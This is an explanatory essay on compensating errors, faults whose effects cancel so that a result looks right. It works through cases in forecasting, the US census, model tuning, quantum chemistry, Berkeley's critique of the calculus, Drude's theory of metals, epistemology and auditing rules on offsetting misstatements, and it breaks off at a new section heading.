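# Compensating errors: how a correct result can hide several faults that cancel

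## What compensating errors are and why checking the result misses them

Compensating errors are two or more faults in a piece of work whose effects wholly or partly cancel, so the result is right or nearly right even though the work is wrong. Accountants use the term for mistakes in a firm's books. AccountingTools' *Compensating error definition* gives the example of a wages expense that is $2,000 too high while the cost of goods sold is $2,000 too low. Compensating errors also occur in scientific models, forecasts, computer programs and mathematical arguments, including those that language models write.

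A firm forecasts that it will sell 50 machines in the north and 50 in the south, but it sells 40 in the north and 60 in the south. The northern forecast was 10 too high and the southern forecast was 10 too low, so the forecast total of 100 was exactly right. The regional figures are the components, the intermediate quantities or steps from which the result is built. The net error is what remains in the result after positive and negative component errors offset each other, which here is zero. The gross error is the sum of the component errors, ignoring their signs, which here is 20. The mistake does no harm if a manager only has to order 100 machines from the factory, but if the manager ships 50 to each region, the north will have ten unsold machines and the south will be ten short.

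The United States census has the same problem on a much larger scale. The Census Bureau (2022) estimated that its 2020 count had a net error of −0.24%, about 782,000 people, which was not statistically different from zero. Its follow-up survey also estimated 18.8 million omissions, people whom the census had not counted correctly. These were offset by erroneous records, mostly duplicates, which made up 2.2% of the count, and by records for which the Bureau had filled in some or all of the details statistically, which made up another 3.4%. The size of the gross error depends on whether a filled-in record counts as an error, and the Census Bureau's *How Good Was the 2010 Census* (2012) found valid arguments on each side. On the Bureau's rounded figures, the gross error is about 15 million if every filled-in record properly stands for one omitted person and about 37 million if none does, many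 times the net error in either case.

The offsetting errors also fell on different groups. The 2020 census undercounted Hispanic residents by 4.99% and overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.64%. In 2010 the net error was even smaller, at 0.01%, and PRB's *Understanding Who Was Missed in the 2010 Census* notes that some people took this as proof of a very accurate census, although the census had missed 16 million people. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Census Accuracy Key Concepts* (2024) treats neither net nor gross accuracy as the "correct" measure, which seems right, since net error is the proper measure for someone who needs only the total.

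The two kinds of error call for different tests. An outcome check compares only the final result with the right answer or with what people observed. A process check examines the intermediate steps or quantities that lead to the result. Comparing the forecast of 100 machines with sales of 100 is an outcome check; comparing 50 with 40 in the north is a process check. In mathematics, an outcome check compares the final answer with an answer key. For a process check in *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by language models line by line and mark the earliest wrong step. This is slow and fallible. The researchers required three experts to agree on each solution and discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree.

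### Four things that are not compensating errors

Several other routes lead from bad work to a good result, or seem to, and they need different treatment.

A lucky guess involves no offset. Its chance of success depends on how many answers are possible. It is one in four on a multiple-choice question with four options, but one in a thousand on the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. An invalid method can also be lucky. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of simplifying 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4, the right answer. This method has only one fault, and nothing offsets it. Applied to 12/24, it also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

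Some errors do not affect the result. Mang and colleagues describe a solver who finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of x, so the answer is still correct. This is not compensation, because correcting the error would not change the answer, whereas correcting only one of two compensating errors would.

An error that someone notices and corrects differs from a compensating error. Suppose a student writes 7 × 8 = 54, spots the slip two lines later, and continues with 56. The final answer rests on the correct product, so the work is untidy but sound. If the student had kept 54 and later added 2 too many by accident, the answer would be the same, but the work would contain two uncorrected faults. Language models may also write a false step and then retract it, so a process check that counts every false line as a fault will reject some good solutions.

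Averaging many independent estimates also makes errors offset each other, and here the offset is welcome. If each of n estimates of the same quantity has a typical error of s, and the errors are independent with no common bias, their average has a typical error of s/√n. A hundred estimates that are typically off by 10 give an average that is typically off by 1. Nobody relies on the individual estimates, and the statistics give a reason, in advance, to expect the offset. The sales forecast has neither excuse. (Averaging also has a limit: if all hundred estimators lean the same way, the lean stays in the average at full size.)

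### One equation, many unknowns

The reason an outcome check misses compensating errors is a matter of counting. Suppose the result depends on n components, with errors e₁ to eₙ. The net error E is then a weighted sum:

$$E = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_n e_n$$

Each weight w measures how strongly an error in that component affects the result. In the sales forecast, both weights are 1. When the result is a product, small percentage errors roughly add, so a factor that is 10% too high and another that is 9% too low give nearly the right answer. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, found this pattern in official forecasts, where errors in energy use were small because larger errors in economic output and in energy used per dollar offset each other. For more complicated calculations, the equation holds approximately as long as the errors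 are small.

An outcome check measures only E. If the result is exactly right, then E = 0, which is one equation in n unknowns. With two components of equal weight, errors of 0 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 10 and −10 or 1,000 and −1,000. With n components, one can choose n − 1 of the errors freely and solve for the last, provided its weight is not zero, so infinitely many faulty combinations pass. Measuring the same total again, however precisely, adds no new equation. Measuring a different result, in which the components carry different weights, does add one, and determining every component's error this way takes n such results.

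One might reply that offsetting errors are a coincidence, so a correct total should still be good evidence that the parts are sound. It is some evidence, but there is less of it than one would think. Suppose the n component errors are independent, follow the normal bell curve around zero with the same spread s, and have equal weights. Once we learn that the total is exactly right, the spread of each component error shrinks from s to

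$$s\sqrt{1 - 1/n}$$

That is a reduction of about 29% for two components and about 5% for ten. A perfect total therefore gives almost no information about the accuracy of any one of ten parts, even when nobody has adjusted them to make the total match.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make this point on logical grounds in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. A model that fails to reproduce the observations must be wrong somewhere, but success does not show that it is right, because more than one model can produce the same output. They add that two or more errors in a model's background assumptions may cancel, and that often "there is no way to know that this cancellation has occurred." Matches still count as evidence, and they do not deny this. The more numerous and varied the matches, the more probable it is that the model is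 free of flaws. In terms of the equation above, variety helps because each new kind of observation weights the components differently.

### Tuning, changed conditions and single repairs

Errors often cancel because someone has adjusted the work until the result came out right, not by coincidence. Tuning a model means adjusting its uncertain parts until its result matches known data. If another part contains an error that the modeller cannot see, tuning introduces a second error of the size and sign needed to cancel the first. We should therefore expect a tuned model to match the data well even when it is faulty.

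The statistician Tony O'Hagan has a very simple example. In O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a machine turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The model leaves out friction, which takes a growing share of the work as effort rises, so that the real output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the model to unlimited data on efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives an efficiency of 0.565. The model now has two faults, a missing friction term and an efficiency that is too low, and around an effort of 3 they cancel almost perfectly. O'Hagan's formulas give these outputs:

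| Version of the model | Work at effort 3 | Work at effort 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Real machine | 1.696 | 4.875 |
| Tuned model (efficiency 0.565, no friction) | 1.695 | 6.780 |
| Efficiency corrected to 0.65, still no friction | 1.950 | 7.800 |
| Friction added, efficiency still 0.565 | 1.474 | 4.238 |

In the right-hand column, where effort is 12, friction takes a much larger share of the work and the low efficiency no longer makes up for it. The component errors in the equation therefore no longer sum to zero, and the tuned model is 39% too high. More data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. With 91 observations instead of 11, the fitted efficiency had less than half the statistical uncertainty but was still wrong. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, explain that observations alone do not determine the parameters of an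 imperfect model, that the best-fitting values need not be the true ones, and that predictions outside the range of the data may be unreliable. Knowledge from outside the fit helps, for instance that no work is lost to friction at zero effort and that the loss grows with effort.

The column for effort 3 shows the effect of a single repair, which corrects one of several compensating errors and leaves the others. If someone measures the machine's efficiency properly and puts 0.65 into the model, that input becomes more accurate, but the output goes from almost exactly right to 15% too high. Adding friction alone makes the output 13% too low. Only both repairs together restore the right answer. If w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ = 0 and a repair sets e₁ to zero, w₂e₂ remains in full. When the errors cancel only partly, a single repair can make the result better or worse. With errors of +10 and −2, removing the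 larger one helps. With +10 and −6, the net error is 4, and removing either one increases it. Both single repairs do harm whenever the smaller error is more than half the size of the larger.

This has an unpleasant practical consequence. Anyone who judges changes by an outcome check alone will reject the correct repair and keep the fault.

A well-known example in quantum chemistry is CCSD(T), a method for computing the energies of molecules that chemists often call the gold standard of their field. It leaves out some of the effects of electrons acting in groups of three and all of the effects of electrons acting in groups of four. *How 'Nonvariational' Are Approximate Coupled Cluster Methods In Practice?* (Martin and Semidalas, 2024) attributes its generally good results for reaction energies to "felicitous error compensation" between these two omissions. According to *W4 theory for computational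 thermochemistry*, the missing three-electron terms generally lower the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms, and the four-electron terms raise it. CCSDT, a more complete method that takes more computation, includes the three-electron terms but still omits the four-electron terms, so it corrects only one of the two omissions. *Analytic Gradients of Approximate Coupled Cluster Methods with Quadruple Excitations* (2020) reports that CCSDT gave worse vibration frequencies than CCSD(T) for one difficult test molecule. The loss of cancellation may explain part of this, but probably not all of it, because a method that also approximates the four-electron terms did worse on the frequencies too, while halving the error in the molecule's total energy.

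### Accidental and structural cancellation

The machine's two faults cancel at an effort of about 3 and at no other positive effort. This is accidental cancellation, which depends on the particular numbers and disappears when they change. In structural cancellation, the method itself guarantees that the errors offset each other in every case. For example, a kitchen scale that always reads 2 grams too high will still give the right weight of flour if the cook weighs the empty bowl, weighs the bowl with the flour in it, and subtracts. Both readings contain the same error, so the subtraction removes it, whatever the bowl and however much flour. This guarantee holds only if the error is the same at both loads. If it grows with the load, the subtraction removes only part of it.

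Real methods can fall between the two. Chemists often want the difference in energy between a reaction's starting substances and its products, and an error common to both sides drops out of the difference. *Accurate Chemistry Collection* (2025) describes a series of reaction types in which the cancellation becomes more systematic as the two sides become more alike. At the opposite extreme, a molecule breaks up completely into atoms, so the two sides have no chemical surroundings in common and errors show most. In his lecture slides, *High-Accuracy Quantum Chemistry* (2024), the chemist Trygve Helgaker calls error cancellation "treacherous: the right answer for the wrong reason."

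Correct results under varied conditions suggest that a cancellation is structural, but only an argument about the method can establish it. This issue arose in 1734, when the philosopher George Berkeley charged that the calculus reached true results by a double mistake. If the two mistakes cancel every time, there must be a reason that they do.

### What share of correct results is flawed

Everything above concerns a single piece of work. Someone who faces a thousand correct answers wants to know how many of them rest on bad work, and a small calculation shows what the number depends on. Call a solution with the right final answer and at least one invalid step a flawed correct solution (many papers call it a "false positive"). Let f be the share of all derivations that contain a flaw, and let b be the chance that a flawed derivation nevertheless lands on the right answer. Assume that sound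 work always gives the right result. Correct answers then come from two sources, the sound derivations, 1 − f, and the lucky part of the flawed ones, fb. The flawed share of correct answers is

$$\frac{fb}{(1-f) + fb}$$

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same split to language models' answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, but they allow that sound reasoning occasionally misses the right answer.

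Suppose 20% of derivations are flawed and a tenth of those reach the right answer. Out of 100 derivations, 80 are sound and correct, 2 are flawed and correct, and 18 are flawed and wrong. The flawed share of correct answers is 2 in 82, or 2.4%, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Now suppose 90% are flawed and a tenth of those still reach the right answer. Then 10 are sound and 9 are flawed but correct, so the share is 9 in 19, or 47%. The share rises because there are far more flawed derivations and far fewer sound ones, even though each flawed derivation is no more likely to reach the right answer than before.

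This is why the flawed share should rise with difficulty. A correct answer is good evidence of a correct derivation on easy problems, where nearly all the work is sound, but much weaker evidence on hard ones, where most attempts go wrong somewhere. Zheng and colleagues found such a rise among language models, from 3.5% of correct answers on grade-school problems to 51.8% on their hardest competition set. The share need not rise, because b may fall as problems get harder. A long algebraic expression, for example, is harder to reach by accident than a small whole number. But b would have to fall a long way. Among correct answers, the ratio of flawed to sound is b × f/(1 − f), and f/(1 − f) is 36 times as large when 90% of derivations are flawed as when 20% are. To hold the flawed share at 2.4%, the chance that a flawed derivation reaches the right answer would have to drop from one in ten to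 one in 360.

The quantity b also covers every way flawed work can reach the right answer, including compensating errors, guesses, invalid tricks that happen to work, and slips that don't affect the result. The formula therefore gives the share of correct answers that come from flawed work, which is only an upper limit on the share in which errors cancelled.

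## Two worked cases: Berkeley on the calculus and Drude on metals

George Berkeley accepted that the theorems of the calculus were true, but he objected to the reasoning behind them. By 1734 mathematicians had used the calculus of Newton and Leibniz for half a century, on problems that older methods could barely handle. In *The Analyst*, Berkeley expected his opponents to reply that true conclusions prove the method sound. He called this an inverted way of arguing, since a false premise or a bad inference can still lead to a true conclusion. He wanted a process check rather than an outcome check, and he carried one out himself on a parabola.

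### The subtangent of a parabola

The curve y² = px is a parabola, and the fixed number p sets how wide it opens. The tangent at a point on the curve is the straight line that just touches the curve there. The subtangent is the distance along the horizontal axis from where the tangent meets the axis to the spot directly below the point. The Greek geometer Apollonius had already proved that the subtangent equals 2x. With p = 1 and x = y = 1, it is 2.

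Leibniz's method gets there as follows. Move a tiny distance dx to the right, and the curve rises by dy. Treat this tiny piece of curve as straight and as part of the tangent. The small triangle with sides dx and dy then has the same shape as the large one whose sides are the subtangent and y, so

$$\text{subtangent} = \frac{y\,dx}{dy}$$

To find dy, the method substitutes the new point into the equation of the curve, which gives (y + dy)² = p(x + dx). Expanding this and subtracting y² = px leaves 2y dy + dy² = p dx. The method then drops dy² as infinitely small compared with the other terms, which gives dy = p dx/2y. When this is substituted into the formula for the subtangent, dx cancels, leaving 2y²/p, which equals 2x, the correct answer.

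Berkeley found two faults in the calculation. The first is treating the curve as straight. Over the distance dx, the tangent rises further than the curve by an amount z, so the correct triangle has height dy + z, and dividing by dy alone makes the subtangent too large. The second is dropping dy², which is not zero. This overstates dy by dy²/2y and makes the subtangent too small. Berkeley then showed that z is also exactly dy²/2y, so the faults cancel.

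Infinitely small quantities are hard to picture, but Berkeley pointed out that the argument works just as well for a foot or a yard. Let dx be 0.21. The curve runs from (1, 1) to (1.21, 1.1), so the true dy is 0.1. The method gives 0.105, which is 0.005 too much, and the tangent rises 0.005 further than the curve. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with dx = 3, where the true dy is 1 and both errors are 0.5.

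| Calculation | Subtangent with dx = 0.21 | Subtangent with dx = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors left in | 0.21/0.105 = 2 | 3/1.5 = 2 |
| Only dy corrected | 0.21/0.1 = 2.1 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Only the gap added | 0.21/0.11 ≈ 1.91 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| Both corrected | 0.21/0.105 = 2 | 3/1.5 = 2 |

Correcting only one of the errors makes the answer wrong, and more so as dx grows. With both errors left in, the answer is exactly 2 whatever the size of dx. This cancellation is structural, meaning that the method guarantees it. The method's wrong value for the rise of the curve, 0.105, is the true rise of the tangent, because dropping dy², the term that makes the curve bend away from its tangent, leaves an equation for the tangent itself. The method therefore calculates the rise of the tangent, mislabels it as the rise of the curve, and then uses it where the rise of the tangent is needed. The same is true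 of any smooth curve, because the terms that the method drops are always the ones that separate the curve from its tangent.

Berkeley's own explanation of why the errors cancel was less satisfactory. His proof that the two errors are equal uses Apollonius's theorem about the tangent, which already contains the answer. Andersen (2011), in *One of Berkeley's arguments on compensating errors in the calculus*, analysed the argument and found it circular. It adequately explains why a known answer comes out right, but a mathematician could not use it to predict that the errors would cancel on a new curve. When Berkeley turned to areas given by higher powers of x, he wrote that the discarded quantities must be equal if the conclusion is true, which comes close to the inverted reasoning he had complained about.

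### Carnot's defence and the move to limits

Lazare Carnot, a French military engineer, tried to show that the errors always cancel. In 1784 the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a clear theory of the infinite in mathematics. Carnot's entry did not win, but he expanded it into a book, published in 1797. He granted that people using the calculus introduce errors deliberately, to make problems easier, and argued that the procedure itself removes them.

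Harthong (1984), in *Lazare Carnot et le calcul infinitésimal*, sets out the argument as a small system of axioms. Some quantities are fixed by the problem, such as x, y, p and the subtangent. Others, such as dx and dy, we may make as small as we please. An "imperfect" equation is one that may be false, but whose error we can also make as small as we please. Carnot's theorem gives two conditions under which an equation is exactly true:

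1. It comes from true or imperfect equations, by steps that leave them at least imperfect.
2. It no longer contains any of the arbitrarily small quantities.

The proof starts from the first condition, which lets us make any error in the final equation as small as we like. The second condition ensures that the equation contains only fixed quantities, so the difference between its two sides is also fixed. A fixed difference smaller than every positive number must be zero. For the parabola, "subtangent = y dx/dy" and "dy = p dx/2y" are both imperfect, but combining them gives "subtangent = 2y²/p", which is exact because dx and dy have disappeared.

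The first condition is the hardest to establish, because it requires checking that each step keeps small errors small, and the calculus constantly divides by tiny quantities. For example, the equation dx = 2dx has an error of only dx, which we can make as small as we please, but dividing both sides by dx gives 1 = 2.

Opinions on Carnot vary. Shores (2008), in *Carnot in the History of the Calculus*, quotes a historian who thought the compensation of errors "a most deplorable choice" of principle. The historian Charles Gillispie, in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Carnot, Lazare-Nicolas-Marguerite* (2008), replies in effect that Carnot meant a procedure that eliminates error altogether, not an excess that happens to balance a shortfall. Andersen likewise treats Carnot's version as essentially different from Berkeley's, and Harthong holds that it could have served mathematics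 as well as the theory that prevailed. The harsh verdict seems unfair to the theorem, although the name makes it understandable.

Mathematicians eventually settled on the theory of limits. Carnot knew an earlier form of it and was unimpressed. In the English translation excerpted in MacTutor's *Reflections on the metaphysical principles of the Infinitesimal Calculus*, he argues that a limit is no easier to define than an infinitely small quantity. His complaint was reasonable in 1797, but in the nineteenth century Bolzano, Cauchy and Weierstrass answered it with a precise definition. A ratio has the limit L if, for any margin we name, the ratio stays within that margin of L whenever the change is small enough but not zero.

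In the example, y dx/dy with the true dy works out as 2 + dy. This is the "only dy corrected" row of the table, which gave 2.1 and 3. To bring it within 0.001 of 2, keep dy below 0.001, and so on for any other margin. The limit is therefore 2, and the modern definition of a tangent makes this limit the subtangent. The calculation needs no second error to rescue it. It also escapes another of Berkeley's objections, that mathematicians first assumed an increment, divided by it, and then declared it to be nothing while keeping the result. Here dy is never zero. (Infinitesimals eventually returned in good standing: in 1966 Abraham Robinson gave them a rigorous theory of their own.)

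### Drude's ratio

The physicist Paul Drude's theory of metals passed its most famous test for many different metals. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz had found that metals which conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, in nearly fixed proportion. The Lorenz number, which is a metal's thermal conductivity κ divided by the product of its electrical conductivity σ and the absolute temperature T, is much the same for most metals. Portland State University's lecture notes put the measured value at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per kelvin squared. In 1900, three years after J. J. Thomson's experiments established the electron, Drude explained this pattern by treating the free electrons in a metal as a gas. The electrons collide at random, with an average time τ between collisions.

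An electric field E pulls on an electron of charge e and mass m and accelerates it at eE/m. Each collision wipes out the gain, so the electrons drift at an average speed of eEτ/m. With n electrons per unit volume, the current is ne²τE/m, and the conductivity is

$$\sigma = \frac{ne^2\tau}{m}$$

Heat flows because electrons from the hotter side carry more energy than electrons from the colder side. The flow depends on their speed v, on the distance vτ that they cover between collisions, and on c, the heat capacity of the electron gas per unit volume, which measures how much its energy rises with each degree. *Electronic Contributions to Thermal Properties* derives the formula κ = ⅓v²τc, where the factor of a third appears because only one of the three directions of motion runs along the flow. Dividing one conductivity by the other gives

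$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma} = \frac{c\,m v^2}{3ne^2}$$

Metals can share the same ratio because the collision time, which differs greatly from metal to metal, has dropped out. For an ordinary gas, c is (3/2)nk and mv² averages 3kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The predicted Lorenz number is then (3/2)(k/e)², or 1.11 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the measured value.

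Drude's published result was twice as large, about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is within 10% of the measurements. Neil Ashcroft and David Mermin explain the doubling in their textbook *Solid State Physics* (1976). Collisions come at random, and a randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall in a long gap between collisions than in a short one, so an average electron has been accelerating for the full average time between collisions, τ. Drude assumed τ/2, which would be correct if collisions came at regular intervals. His electrical conductivity was therefore half what his own model implied. He did not make the same mistake for heat, so his ratio doubled.

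The slip was Drude's smallest error. Quantum theory forbids two electrons to occupy the same state, so the electrons in a metal fill the available states from the bottom up, and the top ones move very fast even at absolute zero. Physicists express the energy of the top level as a temperature, the Fermi temperature T_F, which is about 82,000 K for copper. At room temperature, only the few electrons near the top can absorb heat, because only they have empty states close enough in energy to move into. Drude's heat capacity for copper was about 83 times too large. His mean square speed was about 109 times too small for the electrons as a whole, and 181 times too small for those near the top, which carry the current.

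Drude's model makes the electrons' heat capacity too large and their speed too small. University of Chicago's *Drude vs Reality* (2002) remarks that this sounds contradictory, because both quantities reflect the electrons' energy. In an ordinary gas they rise together. But the heat capacity measures how much the energy changes when the metal warms, while the squared speed measures how much energy there is. The electrons in a metal have a great deal of energy, and warming the metal hardly changes it.

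Arnold Sommerfeld put the quantum values into the theory in 1927. The heat capacity becomes (π²/2)(T/T_F)nk, and mv² for the conducting electrons becomes 2kT_F. Multiply them and the Fermi temperature drops out, which leaves a Lorenz number of (π²/3)(k/e)², or 2.44 × 10⁻⁸. For copper at 300 K, the possible repairs to Drude's result compare as follows:

| What is corrected | Lorenz number (× 10⁻⁸) |
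|---|---|
| Nothing (Drude's result) | 2.2 |
| Only the factor-of-two slip | 1.1 |
| Only the heat capacity | 0.027 |
| Only the squared speed | 404 |
| Heat capacity and squared speed, but not the slip | 4.9 |
| All three | 2.44 |

Correcting only some of Drude's errors always gives a worse result than his. Something similar happened in 1905, when Hendrik Lorentz redid the calculation more carefully, allowing for the spread of speeds in a classical gas. He obtained 2(k/e)², or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which was further from the measurements than Drude's result.

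Portland State University's notes call the classical result fortuitous, and Toffoli (2026), in *The Drude theory of metals*, tells students that the theory sometimes works because errors cancel. "Fortuitous" suits the slip but fits the two large errors less well, because one grows in proportion to T_F/T and the other shrinks in the same proportion. Together they leave a factor of about 2.2 in every metal to which Sommerfeld's formula applies, at every temperature. Drude could not have known this, and nothing in his theory guaranteed it, but checking the ratio in ten more metals would have appeared to confirm the theory each time.

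### The thermoelectric test

The heat capacity of metals was one sign of a fault in Drude's model. At room temperature, atomic vibrations account for nearly all of a metal's heat capacity, about 3k per atom. If each atom also contributed one free electron to Drude's gas, the total should be 50% larger, but experimenters never found the extra. *Electronic Contributions to Thermal Properties* calls this the first major thermal failure of the model. The electrons' actual contribution is noticeable mainly at low temperatures, where the atoms contribute almost nothing.

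The thermoelectric effect gave another warning. Heat one end of a metal bar and keep the other end cold. Electrons from the hot end move faster, so at first there is a net drift towards the cold end, and charge builds up there until its electric field stops the drift. The thermopower Q is the strength of this field for a given temperature gradient. Setting the two opposing drifts equal gives, apart from the sign,

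$$Q = \frac{c}{3ne}$$

The collision time cancels again in the thermopower, but the formula contains no v² to offset the error in the heat capacity, c. Drude's value for c gives a thermopower of k/2e, or 43 microvolts per degree. Ashcroft and Mermin put the measured values for metals at around a hundredth of that, and they identify the discrepancy as the same factor of 100 that occurs twice, and cancels, in the Lorenz number.

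Sommerfeld's heat capacity lowers the predicted thermopower of copper to about 0.5 microvolts per degree. The measured value is about 1.8, which is the same order of magnitude, but its sign is the opposite of the one that free, negatively charged electrons should produce. The thermopower shows clearly that Drude's heat capacity was wrong, and also that correcting it does not make free electrons an adequate theory of copper.

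### Is a true result reached through errors knowledge?

Berkeley answered that mathematicians arrived "though not at Science, yet at Truth." By science he meant demonstration, which requires seeing that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows from them. A person who proceeds blindfold does not have science, even if he reaches the truth. Berkeley added that a true conclusion drawn from false premises must hold because of other principles, which the person who "proved" it may never have thought of.

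Philosophers have argued about a similar question since 1963, when Edmund Gettier published *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but hardly anyone would say that he knows it.

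Michael Clark proposed a remedy in the same year. Smith's reasoning relies on a falsehood, that Jones will get the job, so Clark required that everything a belief rests on also be true. Philosophers call this the "no false lemmas" condition, a lemma being an intermediate step in a proof. Under this condition, Drude would not count as knowing his result, and neither would anyone who found the subtangent by Leibniz's method as Berkeley described it.

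Ted Warfield argued in *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005) that Clark's condition rules out too much. A speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52 people, but one changed seats and he counted her twice. His premise is false, but surely he knows that he has enough handouts. Defenders of Clark's condition can reply that his knowledge rests on a similar belief that is true, such as that there are roughly 53 people. The two sides disagree about whether he must actually have reasoned from that belief or need only have had the evidence for it.

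Even if Warfield is right, his example does not extend to compensating errors. Suppose the speaker wants exactly one handout per person. He counts 53 people and 53 handouts when there are 52 of each, and concludes that the numbers match. They do, but it would be odd to say that he knows it. In Warfield's case, the speaker could correct the head count and still reach the same conclusion, because 100 handouts are enough for 52 people too. In the altered case, correcting only the head count would lead him to conclude, wrongly, that he has a handout to spare.

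Drude's Lorenz number is like the altered case, because correcting his heat capacity alone lowers the prediction to about a hundredth of the measured value. The calculus is harder to classify. Correcting only one of its errors also spoils the answer, but left alone the errors always cancel. Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable method produced it, and on that view a mathematician of 1734 knew that the subtangent was 2 without knowing why the method worked. Berkeley would have said that the mathematician had a skill but not a science, like the sailor who steers by rules from an astronomy he does not understand, and that seems fair. Drude lacked even a reliable rule, since his close match depended on an arithmetic slip about waiting times. He did have good evidence for a more modest claim, which Sommerfeld kept, that the same electrons carry both the charge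 and the heat. This explains why the collision time drops out of the ratio.

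## Accounting: books that balance and misstatements that offset

Double-entry bookkeeping, which Luca Pacioli described in print in 1494, has a built-in outcome check. The bookkeeper records every transaction twice, as a debit and as a credit of the same amount. A debit raises the balance of an account for something the firm owns, such as cash, or for an expense, such as wages. A credit raises the balance of an account for something the firm owes, for the owner's stake, or for sales. The opposite entry lowers the balance. When a shop pays $10,000 in wages, the bookkeeper debits wages because the expense has risen and credits cash because the cash has fallen.

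Since every debit has an equal credit, total debits must equal total credits across the books. To check this, the bookkeeper draws up a trial balance, a list of every account with its balance, and compares the total debit and credit balances. Suppose the shop's owner puts in $20,000, and the shop buys goods for $30,000 on credit. It then sells some of the goods, which cost $24,000, for $40,000 in cash, and pays the wages.

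| Account | Correct balance | Balance with two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Unsold goods | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | 24,000 | 22,000 |
| Wages | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Total debits | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Owed to suppliers | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Owner's capital | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Sales | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total credits | 90,000 | 90,000 |

In the right-hand column, the bookkeeper has added up two accounts wrongly. Wages are $2,000 too high and the cost of goods sold is $2,000 too low, the same pair of errors as in AccountingTools' definition. The totals still agree, and the profit is still $6,000. But the owner would think 45 cents of every dollar of sales is left after paying for the goods, instead of the true 40 cents, and might cut prices or staff as a result.

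If the bookkeeper finds and corrects only the error in wages, the debits fall to $88,000 and the trial balance fails. In accounting this is helpful, because the new $2,000 gap shows that another error remains. The bookkeeper can confirm the correct wages from a payslip, so nobody is tempted to undo the correction.

A trial balance also misses several kinds of single error:

- Omission: the bookkeeper never records a supplier's invoice for $500, so debits and credits are both $500 too low.
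- Duplication: the bookkeeper records the same invoice twice.
- Original entry: the bookkeeper enters an invoice for $540 as $450 on both sides.
- Commission: one customer's payment goes into another customer's account.
- Principle: the bookkeeper treats a new $900 till as a repair, which makes expenses too high and the shop's assets too low.
- Complete reversal: a customer pays off a debt of $300, and the bookkeeper credits cash and debits the customer instead of the other way round. Cash is then $600 too low, and the customer seems to owe $600 too much.

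None of these errors involves two faults that offset each other. The trial balance misses them because it compares the books only with themselves, which is a weaker test than comparing them with the right answer. Finding them requires a process check, in which someone compares the entries with invoices, bank statements and the goods in the storeroom. Such checks take up much of an auditor's time.

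### Materiality and the rules on offsetting

Many of the errors that auditors find are too small to matter. Auditors therefore ask whether a misstatement is material, meaning that there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The main American guidance is *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), written by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. Some companies had been treating any misstatement under 5% as immaterial. The bulletin accepts 5% as a rough first screen, but notes that a smaller misstatement can still matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast or earns the managers a bonus.

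The staff want companies and auditors to judge each misstatement separately before looking at the combined effect. If one misstatement makes the accounts as a whole materially wrong, they remain so even if an opposite misstatement elsewhere offsets it. Misstatements that are immaterial individually can still be material together.

The staff's example is a company that overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount. Suppose its true revenue is $100 million and its true expenses are $90 million, but it reports $120 million and $110 million. Its reported profit of $10 million is correct, but investors would think the company is a fifth larger than it is and keeps 8.3 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit instead of 10.

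Companies have kept making the argument that the staff rejected in 1999. In *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, wrote that companies "often argue" that an error is immaterial because other errors offset it. He repeated that the combined effect does not justify calling the individual errors immaterial. He also wrote that a company might want to call them immaterial because correcting past accounts can force executives to return pay, lower the share price and bring lawsuits.

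Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 450, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. They keep a list of every misstatement they find, except clearly trivial ones, and ask management to correct them all. Offsetting becomes an issue when management refuses. If a misstatement is material, it is "unlikely that it can be offset by other misstatements", according to the standard, which gives the same example of overstated revenue and expenses. Offsetting "may be appropriate" within the same account balance or class of transactions, but before offsetting even immaterial misstatements, auditors have to consider the risk that others remain undetected.

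This wording is unchanged in the latest revisions. It is paragraph A19 of the British edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) updated in September 2025. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB, 2026) moved it to paragraph A20 in its edition for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

Auditing rules have become stricter about fraud. A new paragraph 6 in the XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 450* (2026) requires auditors to evaluate whether any misstatement they identify indicates fraud. The change follows the international revision of the fraud standard, for which the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) also gives an effective date of 15 December 2026. An auditor who finds two errors that conveniently offset each other will therefore have to ask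 how each arose, even if their net effect is tiny.

### Errors that build up or reverse over time

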